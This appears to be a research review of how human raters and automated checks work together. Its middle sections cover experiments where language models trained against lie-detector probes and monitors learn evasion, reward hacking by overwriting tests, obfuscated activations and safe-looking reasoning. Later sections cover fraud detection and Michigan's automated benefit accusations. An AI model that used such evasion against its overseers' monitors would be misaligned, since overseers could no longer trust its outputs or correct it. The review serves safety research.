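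Giving people only part of the problem also avoids showing them a verdict on the whole item. Xu and colleagues had the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those on which it was least confident. The AI then combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on low-confidence questions about long texts. Accuracy on the deception items was zero because the AI's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

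Many non-perceptual checks, such as a probe that gives one score for a whole response, have no evidence of this kind to show.

### How common complementarity is

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, including those on hotel reviews and birds in the table above. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23), although complementarity did occur in some cases.

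Combining people with the machine worked better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). The machine is usually more accurate in scalable oversight, and it was in both the lie-detection and the fake-review experiments. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

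In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The average therefore measures assisted judgment and provides little evidence about routing or averaging. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance. Their combined result was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Newer evidence has not settled whether the average is improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears if the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI, the loss was larger (*g* = −0.35). Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the work did better than others, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents searched for the papers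 and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The update excluded simple classifiers, so it would leave out a lie detector like Kleinberg and Verschuere's.

### Why the results differ

When a person makes the final decision, the pair's accuracy equals the machine's accuracy, plus the share of items where the person corrects a mistake, minus the share where the person reverses a right answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) applies a similar analysis to seven sets of medical cases. In three, doctors and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other four, the AI outperformed unaided doctors, and the doctors did not correct enough of its errors.

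Low overlap between people's and machines' errors does not guarantee such corrections. In the lie-detection experiment, unaided people were right on 55 of the 100 descriptions that the program got wrong. Perfect routing between people and the program would have raised accuracy from 69% to 86%. But people guessing at random would also be right on about half of the program's errors, and nobody could say which half. In the deepfake experiments, overlap was also low, but people's and machines' judgments were both informative, so even a simple average helped.

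Postiglione and colleagues' detectors were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. On the home videos, their confidence averaged 0.798 when wrong and 0.815 when right, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. People's confidence averaged 0.767 when wrong and 0.901 when right. A routing rule for such videos might therefore work better if it used the person's confidence rather than the detector's. Visible features of a video would help less. Detectors did better on larger faces and cleaner images, but 20 such features together explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy.

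Distribution shift can also change whether people or detectors are more accurate. In an experiment on synthetic speech, *Warning* reports that detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 on the kind of recordings they were trained on but 0.25 on other recordings, where they tended to rate real speech as more suspicious than fake speech. Listeners scored about 0.74. Any human correction would therefore make the results worse on familiar recordings, and the detector would make them worse on unfamiliar ones. *Is this real?* found a similar reversal between types of media, with the machine better at recognizing fake face images and people better at recognizing fake videos. A weight or cutoff chosen on one kind of item may therefore be wrong for another.

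People who make the final decision also need to know when to distrust the machine. In the bird experiment, they could compare its label with the picture and might notice a wrong one. Someone reading a hotel review has little to compare the machine's verdict with. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine, which would explain why it matters so much whether the person or the machine is better at the task. This is a problem for non-perceptual checks, because they are meant to catch errors that raters cannot see.

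Feedback might teach people when to distrust a machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When people saw the machine's explanations but never learned the answers, the person and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may have affected the results.

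Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, so it may not help raters use checks that produce only a score. Developers can give feedback only on items with known answers, so raters would not learn how far to trust the check on other errors.

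## Training experiments in which the check shapes the reward

In the pairing experiments, people and checks evaluated existing outputs, so the model could not adapt to the check. Once a check's result is part of the reward, a model can learn to pass a lie detector either by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. The detector stops flagging outputs in both cases, so fewer flags during training are weak evidence of better behavior.

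### A lie detector that decides who rates what

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* models such a pairing directly. Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the research organization FAR.AI, imagined a developer with careful, expensive raters who recognize lies and cheap raters who miss lies and tend to prefer replies that contain them. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an assistant knows that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

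The careful raters label 5% of the examples, and the developer trains a probe on those labels. The probe then scores the other replies. Careful raters review the ones it flags, and cheap raters judge the rest. A truthful reply earns a reward of 1 and a lie that the probe catches earns −1. A lie that it misses earns 2, because the cheap raters like it better than the truth. If the probe catches a share *d* of all lies, the average reward for lying is

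2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

which is below 1 whenever *d* is more than a third. Even a weak probe should therefore make honesty the better strategy for a model that cannot tell which lies will get through. Some models nevertheless went on lying when the probe caught more than half of the lies in the training data, so they must have learned to tell mostly the kinds it missed.

Whether this happened depended on the training method. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore discover by trial and error which lies go undetected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of replies, so the model has little room to explore. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

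| Training method | Lies the probe caught in the training data | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of replies once the probe's detection rate fell below about 70%. With DPO, they lied in under 25% at realistic detection rates. The model lied in 22% of its replies before this training, so in the worse cases DPO prevented an increase in lying but did not make the model more honest.

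Developers can also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, which is called KL regularization. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, while under a weak one about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a probe that caught 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. This remedy works only if the starting model is already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that it is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties.

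The 68% and 91% detection rates come from the same probe at two thresholds, with false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%. Among 60,000 truthful replies and 60,000 lies, the more sensitive setting would flag about 600 truthful replies instead of 60, and about 13,800 more lies. The developer would pay for about 14,300 extra reviews, only 540 of them of truthful replies, and get a much safer training run. A false alarm does little harm here because a careful rater corrects it before it affects the reward.

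### The cost of careful raters

Suppose the training data contains 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful replies, and the probe detects 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the truthful replies. It flags 48,000 lies and 600 truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave estimate that the developer could avoid all 48,600 expensive reviews by penalizing every flagged reply automatically. In early tests, this produced mostly honest models when the detection rate was between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again, probably because the probe was also penalizing many truthful replies.

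The probe can save labor even with careful reviews if lies are rarer. Suppose only 12,000 of the 120,000 replies are lies. Raters have to read about 3,000 replies to find 300 lies, and those 300 are enough to train a probe with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. That probe flags 15,000 replies, which brings the total to 18,000 reviews. Without a probe, careful raters checking at random would have to review more than a third of the replies, or over 40,000, before lying stopped increasing the model's expected reward. However, random checks have the advantage of missing lies without any pattern, so a model can't learn which kinds of lies escape them.

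The raters in this experiment were simulated with a fixed rule that depended only on whether a reply was true and whether the probe had flagged it, and the careful ones never made a mistake. Real raters might do worse, since people in the lie-detection experiments described earlier often overruled correct accusations. If careful raters dismissed one correct flag in five, a detection rate of 91% would fall to about 73%, close to the level at which GRPO models became deceptive. The data also had no measure of usefulness, so the experiment could not show whether honesty made replies less useful.

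### What the penalty changes inside the model

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied the question in programming, where their model could earn reward by writing the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend. When the researchers added a penalty from a deception probe, some models stayed honest. Others wrote deceptive text that the probe did not flag, or their activations changed so that the probe no longer recognized deceptive text.

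Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the change in activations to ordinary drift during reinforcement learning, because it occurred with or without the penalty. The penalty encouraged only the change in what the model wrote. A large enough penalty, combined with strong KL regularization, could produce honest models.

They also give a theoretical reason for this. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, each answer changes the model's weights roughly in proportion to

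(task reward − λ · probe score) × ∇ log P(answer),

where λ is the size of the penalty and the last factor is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The probe's score only determines how much more or less likely the answer becomes. The formula has no term for how the score of the same answer would change if the activations moved. A developer can add such a term by computing the gradient through the probe itself, and training then changes the activations directly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that this badly damaged the original probe even when reward hacking declined, although newly fitted linear probes still worked.

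More recent evidence conflicts with part of this account. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems in which it could overwrite the tests. In most runs, penalties from a probe or a language-model judge failed to prevent reward hacking. The activations also shifted, lowering the probe's scores, even though no gradient passed through the probe. The shift disappeared when the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, which ordinary drift would not easily explain. Some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

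The two experiments used different tasks and probes, so both results could be correct. For now, a developer should not assume that a probe will stay reliable just because the penalty affects the model only through its reward.

Wong and colleagues also simulated checks by randomly flipping some of the correct verdicts. These simulated checks, at 70% or 90% accuracy, suppressed reward hacking as well as or better than real checks that were at least as accurate before training. A real check's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and testing the check's accuracy before training does not show how easily a model can learn it. Four language-model judges scored similarly on such a test, but the model trained with the best of them later solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for one of the others.

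A stronger penalty suppressed more cheating but encouraged more evasion. In 40% of the runs with the heaviest penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. Milder design changes helped in other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The basic probe penalty did nothing to prevent this, but using a more sensitive threshold and easier questions and discarding flagged answers together reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points. In a task that involved writing short biographies, a similar redesign of the probe reduced invented facts by only nine points. The probe had caught 68% of errors in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model changed.

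### Probes as a reward for accuracy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors, whereas the probes described so far penalized bad behavior. In *Features as Rewards*, they trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the model corrects or withdraws it. A further probe grades the result, and that grade becomes part of the reward. The labels for training the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, not from human raters.

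The main attraction of using the check in training is its lower cost. Goodfire reports that about 360 training steps in *Features as Rewards* cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps if Gemini had graded every correction.

The trained system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model on 999 test questions, but most of this reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers.

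| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed within the answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals repair individual claims | 12.5 |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes could expect only the first ten points. Much of the largest part doesn't come from training either. Goodfire prevented 24.9% of false claims by inserting corrections into the untrained model's answers, which headed off later errors. The full system also benefited from generating 32 candidate corrections and using a probe to choose the best.

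During training, a frozen copy of the original model read the text that the learning model wrote, and the probes scored the copy's activations. The learning model could therefore change its score only by changing its text, not by shifting its own activations. Goodfire reports that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations afterwards. A frozen copy does not stop the model from learning to write text that the probes misjudge, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that a penalty encourages this kind of evasion.

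Freezing the probe is a different measure and can have the opposite result. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that trained models using gradients computed through probes on their own activations. Fixed probes soon stopped detecting harmful answers, although the model still gave them. When the researchers kept updating the probes on the model's current activations, harmful answers became much rarer, and in a separate experiment a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. The model trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright but often changed the subject or produced disrupted text, because the probe penalized bad answers without specifying a good one.

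Fel and colleagues compared two sources of reward on harmful requests, a probe on a frozen copy of the model and probes that were continuously updated. For the same general usefulness, the probe on the frozen copy reduced harmfulness more and left the trained model easier to monitor.

### The dispute over training on monitoring signals

Developers have few ways to find out how a model produces its outputs, and critics argue that training on any of them will make it unreliable. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says that developers should train only on final outputs and never on the techniques they use to inspect a model's workings. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the argument: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

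*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 survey of the debate, gives the reply of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda points out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, such as raters' approval, so experiments are needed to determine whether activations are more dangerous to train on than outputs. Activations might also help specify things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test.

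Bronson Schoen responds that the important difference is that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, while one who trains on activations has nothing deeper to check. Nanda answers that activations can be tested in many ways, and that a different probe may work after one has failed. Schoen also worries that companies will use any useful method until someone demonstrates that it hides misbehavior.

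Nanda has a narrower worry that if a developer keeps retraining probes during the run, the model might end up without any activations that a probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a reassuring result: new probes for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, about the same as before. But the main test used examples similar to the probes' training data. It shows that the model still distinguishes honest from dishonest text, but is weaker evidence about whether a new probe would catch the lies that this model still tells.

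Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models but defends a different design, in which the reward cannot directly change the part of the system that the check reads. In a later correction, Byrnes concedes that even a system with this design would learn to repeat an undetected deception if it happened to try one.

Others accept such training under certain conditions. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that developers run safety evaluations on the model from before the training and make that version as widely available as the new one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?* argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it. The survey favors training on several strong and varied checks while keeping others out. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of either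 its output or its reasoning learned to use its reasoning to get hidden flaws in code past that monitor. It could not do so when trained against both monitors.

The experiments support the critics' prediction that evasion can happen, but they don't show that it always will. A check's accuracy before training was a poor guide to the outcome, so the experiments give developers no reliable way to predict whether evasion will occur. Developers therefore need independent evidence during and after training, whichever side is right about the long run.

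### Keeping one check out of training

The simplest precaution is to keep at least one check out of the reward entirely, and that check should make different mistakes from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues found that when a model learned to get past one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% and the accuracy of three judges they had kept out of training fell by 30% to 34%. Another judge of the same kind is therefore a poor choice for the reserved check. A check that measures something else, such as the model's consistency across related questions, is a better candidate, though it also needs testing after training.

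Keeping a check out of the reward can be difficult. Many developers want to reserve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against training that reasoning to "look nice". Yet Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal, one of which went unnoticed for a long time. Even perfect separation may not be enough, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding safe-looking outputs can also make the reasoning look safer than it is. The paper describes two ways to reduce this effect.

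Fresh human audits provide a second comparison. Auditors read a random sample of outputs, including ones that no check flagged, with more time and better evidence than ordinary raters have. Their verdicts must also stay out of the reward. Ordinary ratings can't replace these audits if the developer trains on them, because the remaining errors will tend to be the ones those raters miss.

The formula given earlier for estimating a true share from a flagged share shows what to compare. Suppose a check starts with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Late in training it flags 1.9% of outputs. If its error rates have not changed, the share of bad outputs is

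(0.019 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 1%,

so auditors who read 500 random outputs should find about five bad ones. If they find 30, or 6%, the check has stopped working. Assuming that its false-alarm rate is still 1%, its detection rate has fallen to about 16%. Ten bad outputs would be a less certain warning, since chance alone would produce at least that many about 3% of the time. An audit of this size will detect a collapse but may miss a gradual decline, so the developer should repeat it and combine the results.

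When the check and the audits diverge, the developer should stop training on the check and return to an earlier version of the model. It is tempting to add the reserved check to the reward, but that would use up the remaining independent evidence. Discarding the model and trying a different training method is safer. The survey illustrates this with an example from Matt MacDermott, in which only 10% of training methods produce a well-behaved model. A test passes 90% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If the developer penalizes failures during training and every model learns to pass, the chance that the final model is well behaved remains 10%. If the developer only discards models that fail, the chance for a model that passes is

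(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Discarding models that fail the test is expensive. Only 18% would pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six models for each one that did. Half of the models that passed would still be badly behaved. Discarding models is also a mild form of selection, so a developer who tries enough candidates will eventually find one that passes because of the test's mistakes.

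Audits miss errors that people can't recognize, so the developer also needs to test the reserved check on cases with independently known answers, such as the hidden goals described earlier. The developer should decide before training how large a gap will stop the run. By the time a gap appears, the model may be performing well on every measure in the reward, and the developer will be under strong pressure to explain the gap away.

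## Field records from payment, benefit and accounting fraud

Banks, online shops and government agencies look for a few frauds among huge numbers of honest payments and claims. Many of them routinely pair automated checks with human investigators. Their records cover years of real decisions, and some reveal problems that would not appear in a one-hour experiment.

### From score to verdict

In card payments, a model scores every transaction for risk, using details such as the amount and the payment terminal. The transactions with the highest scores become alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a fixed number of alerts each day, few enough for investigators to handle.

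The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes how an investigator opens an alert, sees the transaction's details and score, and calls the cardholder. The investigator then labels the transaction "genuine" or "fraudulent", and that label becomes training data for the model. The bank immediately blocks any card it suspects.

Some companies automate decisions on the clearer cases. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online merchant whose model scores orders from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects the 3% that score above 617. Analysts review the orders in between and some that the merchant's own rules flag.

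Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, give three reasons why card fraud is hard to detect: customers and fraudsters change their habits, genuine transactions far outnumber frauds, and proof of fraud comes late. Most labels come from customers who report a payment they did not make, often several days afterwards. In related work, Dal Pozzolo got the best results by training one model on investigators' verdicts on alerts and another on these later labels, then combining their scores. Alerts are a small and unusually risky sample, so a single model trained on both kinds of label can learn too little from them.

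### Fraud that nobody labels

Investigators' verdicts cover only the transactions that raised an alert. If the model gives a new kind of fraud a low score, no investigator looks at it, and the training data either omits it or labels it as genuine. The next version of the model learns to give such transactions low scores too. Cardholders report some of the fraud that the model misses, but a false benefit claim has no cardholder to report it.

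*PixSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of fraud in instant payments, points out that when a bank blocks a transaction, it doesn't find out whether the transaction was fraudulent. Unless the customer protests, the bank may count a blocked legitimate payment as a prevented fraud. The simulator records whether each transaction is fraudulent, including the blocked ones, so researchers can measure errors that a real bank cannot see.

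A real bank can use random audits. Suppose its model raises 1,000 alerts on 100,000 transactions, and investigators confirm 300 frauds. They then check 1,000 of the other 99,000 transactions, chosen at random, and find five more. The estimated number of missed frauds is

99,000 × 5/1,000 = 495,

so the model caught 300 of about 795 frauds, or 38%. Because the sample contains only five frauds, the number missed could plausibly be as low as 160 or as high as 1,150, which puts the detection rate somewhere between 21% and 65%. When the bank retrains its model, each audited transaction should count 99 times, because it stands for 99 that raised no alert.

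Audits take up investigators' time, which automation is supposed to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, measured this trade-off by simulating audits on past e-commerce payments. The system could approve payments automatically only if the audits gave strong evidence that at most 2% of them were fraudulent. When it audited 5% of payments, people had to review 27.0% of all payments because there was too little evidence to automate more. At an audit rate of 10% the total fell to 23.2%, and at 30% it rose to 37.6% because the audits took so much work.

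On one day, the rule allowed the system to approve payments with low scores because earlier audits had found 85 frauds in 6,643 such payments, a rate of 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate was unlikely to exceed 1.9%. The system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, and analysts decided the other 490. They also audited 308 of the approved payments, for 798 reviews in all. About 1.5% of the approved payments turned out to be fraudulent. In the same data, the evidence was never strong enough to allow automatic blocking, which required that at most 5% of blocked payments be legitimate.

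Those audits were on average 15 days old, and fraud may have changed since. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about today's error rate unless the organization assumes some limit on how fast that rate can change. The system automatically approved 84% of payments when Deng assumed no change, but only 5% when Deng allowed the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day.

### How analysts use a model's score

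Two experiments tested what happens when professional fraud analysts see a model's score. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021), and Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it under more realistic conditions. Both used the same three analysts and orders from the same merchant, mostly ones for which the model's score was inconclusive. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then the model's score too, and finally an explanation as well, listing the six features that most influenced the score. The researchers tried three common explanation methods, so the table gives ranges across the three.

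| Experiment | What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, half of orders fraudulent | Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 seconds |
| | Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| | Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 43.0–50.3 seconds |
| 2022, 15% of orders fraudulent | Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 seconds |
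| | Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 seconds |
| | Details, score and explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 57.7–67.3 seconds |

The score made analysts faster both times, but it lowered their accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The first result is weaker, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. It also came from an artificial sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, and analysts used to much less fraud may approve too many orders there. The second experiment matched the merchant's real fraud rate for reviewed orders, included more orders per condition, and let analysts escalate suspicious orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

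Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, since approving every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated how much revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value and a refused legitimate order as a loss of 0.8 times. Mistakes cost 9.5% of the possible revenue when analysts saw only the order details and 8.9% when they also saw the score, a difference that could be due to chance. The score reduced false alarms from 18.7% to 12.0%, but analysts still missed about half of the frauds, which were the more expensive errors.

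Analysts saved time largely because they were more willing to decide alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the time for each escalated order, and the score reduced escalations from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%. That reduction would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

In the second experiment, explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, although the analysts reported more confidence in those decisions. Explanations made of randomly chosen features led to about the same performance as real ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the same signals as the analysts, so its score helped the analysts reach the same conclusions sooner. If so, this kind of check saves labor but does little to catch what people miss.

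Three analysts are too few to represent a profession. They also went through the conditions in the same order each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement in the second experiment.

### Matching alerts to analysts

Analysts differ in what they are good at, and each can review only so many cases a day. Researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, have tested whether a program can use these differences when it assigns alerts. They had no large public record of real analysts' decisions, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 analysts reviewing bank account applications. Each simulated analyst's error rate depended on the details of the application. Some followed a fraud detection model's score closely, and some wrongly rejected older customers more often.

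Each method's score was a weighted total of its errors, with a missed fraud counting as much as about 19 false alarms, so lower was better. When the model decided every case, the score was 918. Giving uncertain cases to analysts at random reduced it to between 746 and 768, depending on the analysts' capacity. A program that predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly did no better overall, scoring 765 to 790. Frauds were so rare that the program probably had too few examples to learn which analysts missed them. It did help with some teams whose members made simpler, more predictable mistakes.

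A later method, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), had more success. It estimated how likely each of nine simulated analysts was to judge each alert correctly, then assigned a whole batch of alerts at once without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. For each past alert, it needed a verdict from only one analyst, which is all that most companies have.

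The new method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, the mistakes per 100 alerts were equivalent to 4.6 missed frauds when a model decided every alert, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. In another, where a missed fraud counted as much as 88 false alarms, the new method did no better than random assignment. The simulated analysts did not learn, get tired or consult one another, as real analysts do. *PixSim* mentions a more recent method that takes fatigue into account.

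### First digits in accounts

Accountants also look for statistical signatures that nobody could notice in a single invoice. In many collections of financial figures, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d*:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of amounts should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. An account that grows at a steady rate spends more time on low first digits. At 10% a year, it takes about 24 years to go from $1 million to $10 million, and it spends more than seven of those years below $2 million but only about one above $9 million.

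Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices whose amounts follow Benford's law. About 458 should begin with 9, with a standard deviation of about 21. If an employee who can approve payments below $1,000 replaces 100 of the invoices with invented ones for $900 to $999, about 553 will begin with 9. That is 4.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which gives an auditor good reason to look closer. The auditor still has to go through all 553 to find the 100 false ones, and legitimate invoices from a supplier with a standard fee of $950 could cause the same excess. Ten invented invoices would raise the count by only half a standard deviation, too little to notice.

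Some famous frauds left unusual patterns of digits. In 1993 an Arizona court convicted a manager in the state treasurer's office who had written 23 checks, worth nearly $2 million, to a fake supplier. Most were for slightly less than $100,000, and more than 90% of the amounts began with 7, 8 or 9, compared with the 15% that Benford's law of first digits predicts. Economists later found that Greece's official economic statistics departed from the law more than those of any other euro country. By then, European officials had established that Greece had misreported its deficit.

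In both examples, people knew the figures were false before anyone published the digit analysis. The examples show that false figures can violate Benford's law, but they don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for accounts whose honesty is unknown. Many honest figures also violate it, such as prices set just below a round number or expenses with a fixed limit. Passing the test is also weak evidence of honesty, because cash that an employee pockets before recording it leaves no digits to analyze, and a manager who takes bribes may approve invoices whose amounts look normal.

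### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
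| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers 21%. Automated monitoring accounts for few cases, even though many organizations have it. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organizations said they used some form of data analysis against fraud.

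ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest case they had investigated in roughly the previous 21 months, so these figures do not show that tips are 14 times as effective as monitoring. Suppose a company's monitoring system stops 1,000 small frauds within a week but misses a large one, which a colleague reports a year later. The examiner would describe only the large one, and the survey results would include one success for tips and none for monitoring.

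The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds and investigations that were unfinished or had not identified a culprit. It doesn't count false tips or false alarms, so it cannot show how much work each method created per fraud found. The shorter time for monitoring is hard to interpret, because monitoring may find frauds sooner or may mostly find the kinds that are easy to spot early. The survey does establish that many large frauds escape automated checks until a person with inside knowledge speaks up, which is a good reason to keep channels for complaints open.

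### Michigan's automated accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than most organizations by using software to accuse people of fraud without human review. The agency was under financial pressure after the 2008 recession, and according to the University of Michigan (2024) it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. It used the new Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to determine whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and was applied to cases going back to 2007.

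During that time it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed many of these accusations. The table combines results for computer-only cases, from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), with interim results for cases that had involved staff, from the Associated Press (2017).

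| Who handled the case | Cases reviewed | Accusations reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| The computer and some staff, as of May 2017 | about 14,000 | about 44% |

The agency's own announcement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave a slightly higher figure of 47.5% for the staff-assisted cases it had reviewed that year. By August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If that total includes the computer-only cases, the state reversed about 58% of the others. (WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) quotes officials as saying that 85% of the original fraud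 filings had been reversed.)

These percentages are shares of accusations, not false-alarm rates, because they don't count the honest claimants whom MiDAS did not accuse. Precision was about 7% for accusations the computer made alone and, in the interim review, a little over half for those that involved staff. Staff involvement probably helped, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases that staff handled.

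One reason is that employees started from a computer-generated accusation. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the system identified these cases before staff got involved or contacted the claimant. The file may show that two records disagree, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch can also come from an honest mistake by the claimant or an error in the data.

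According to a September 2014 report cited by Government Technology, cases from before MiDAS made up a third of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because they relied on data converted from an older system. If the conversion introduced a mistake, an employee who checked the accusation against the converted record would find that the two agreed.

Claimants were best able to correct such a mistake, but they often had no fair chance to respond. State auditors found in April 2016 that the agency had not properly notified people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditors wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people.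 Without the claimant's account, an employee reviewing the computer's conclusion had little evidence except what the computer supplied.

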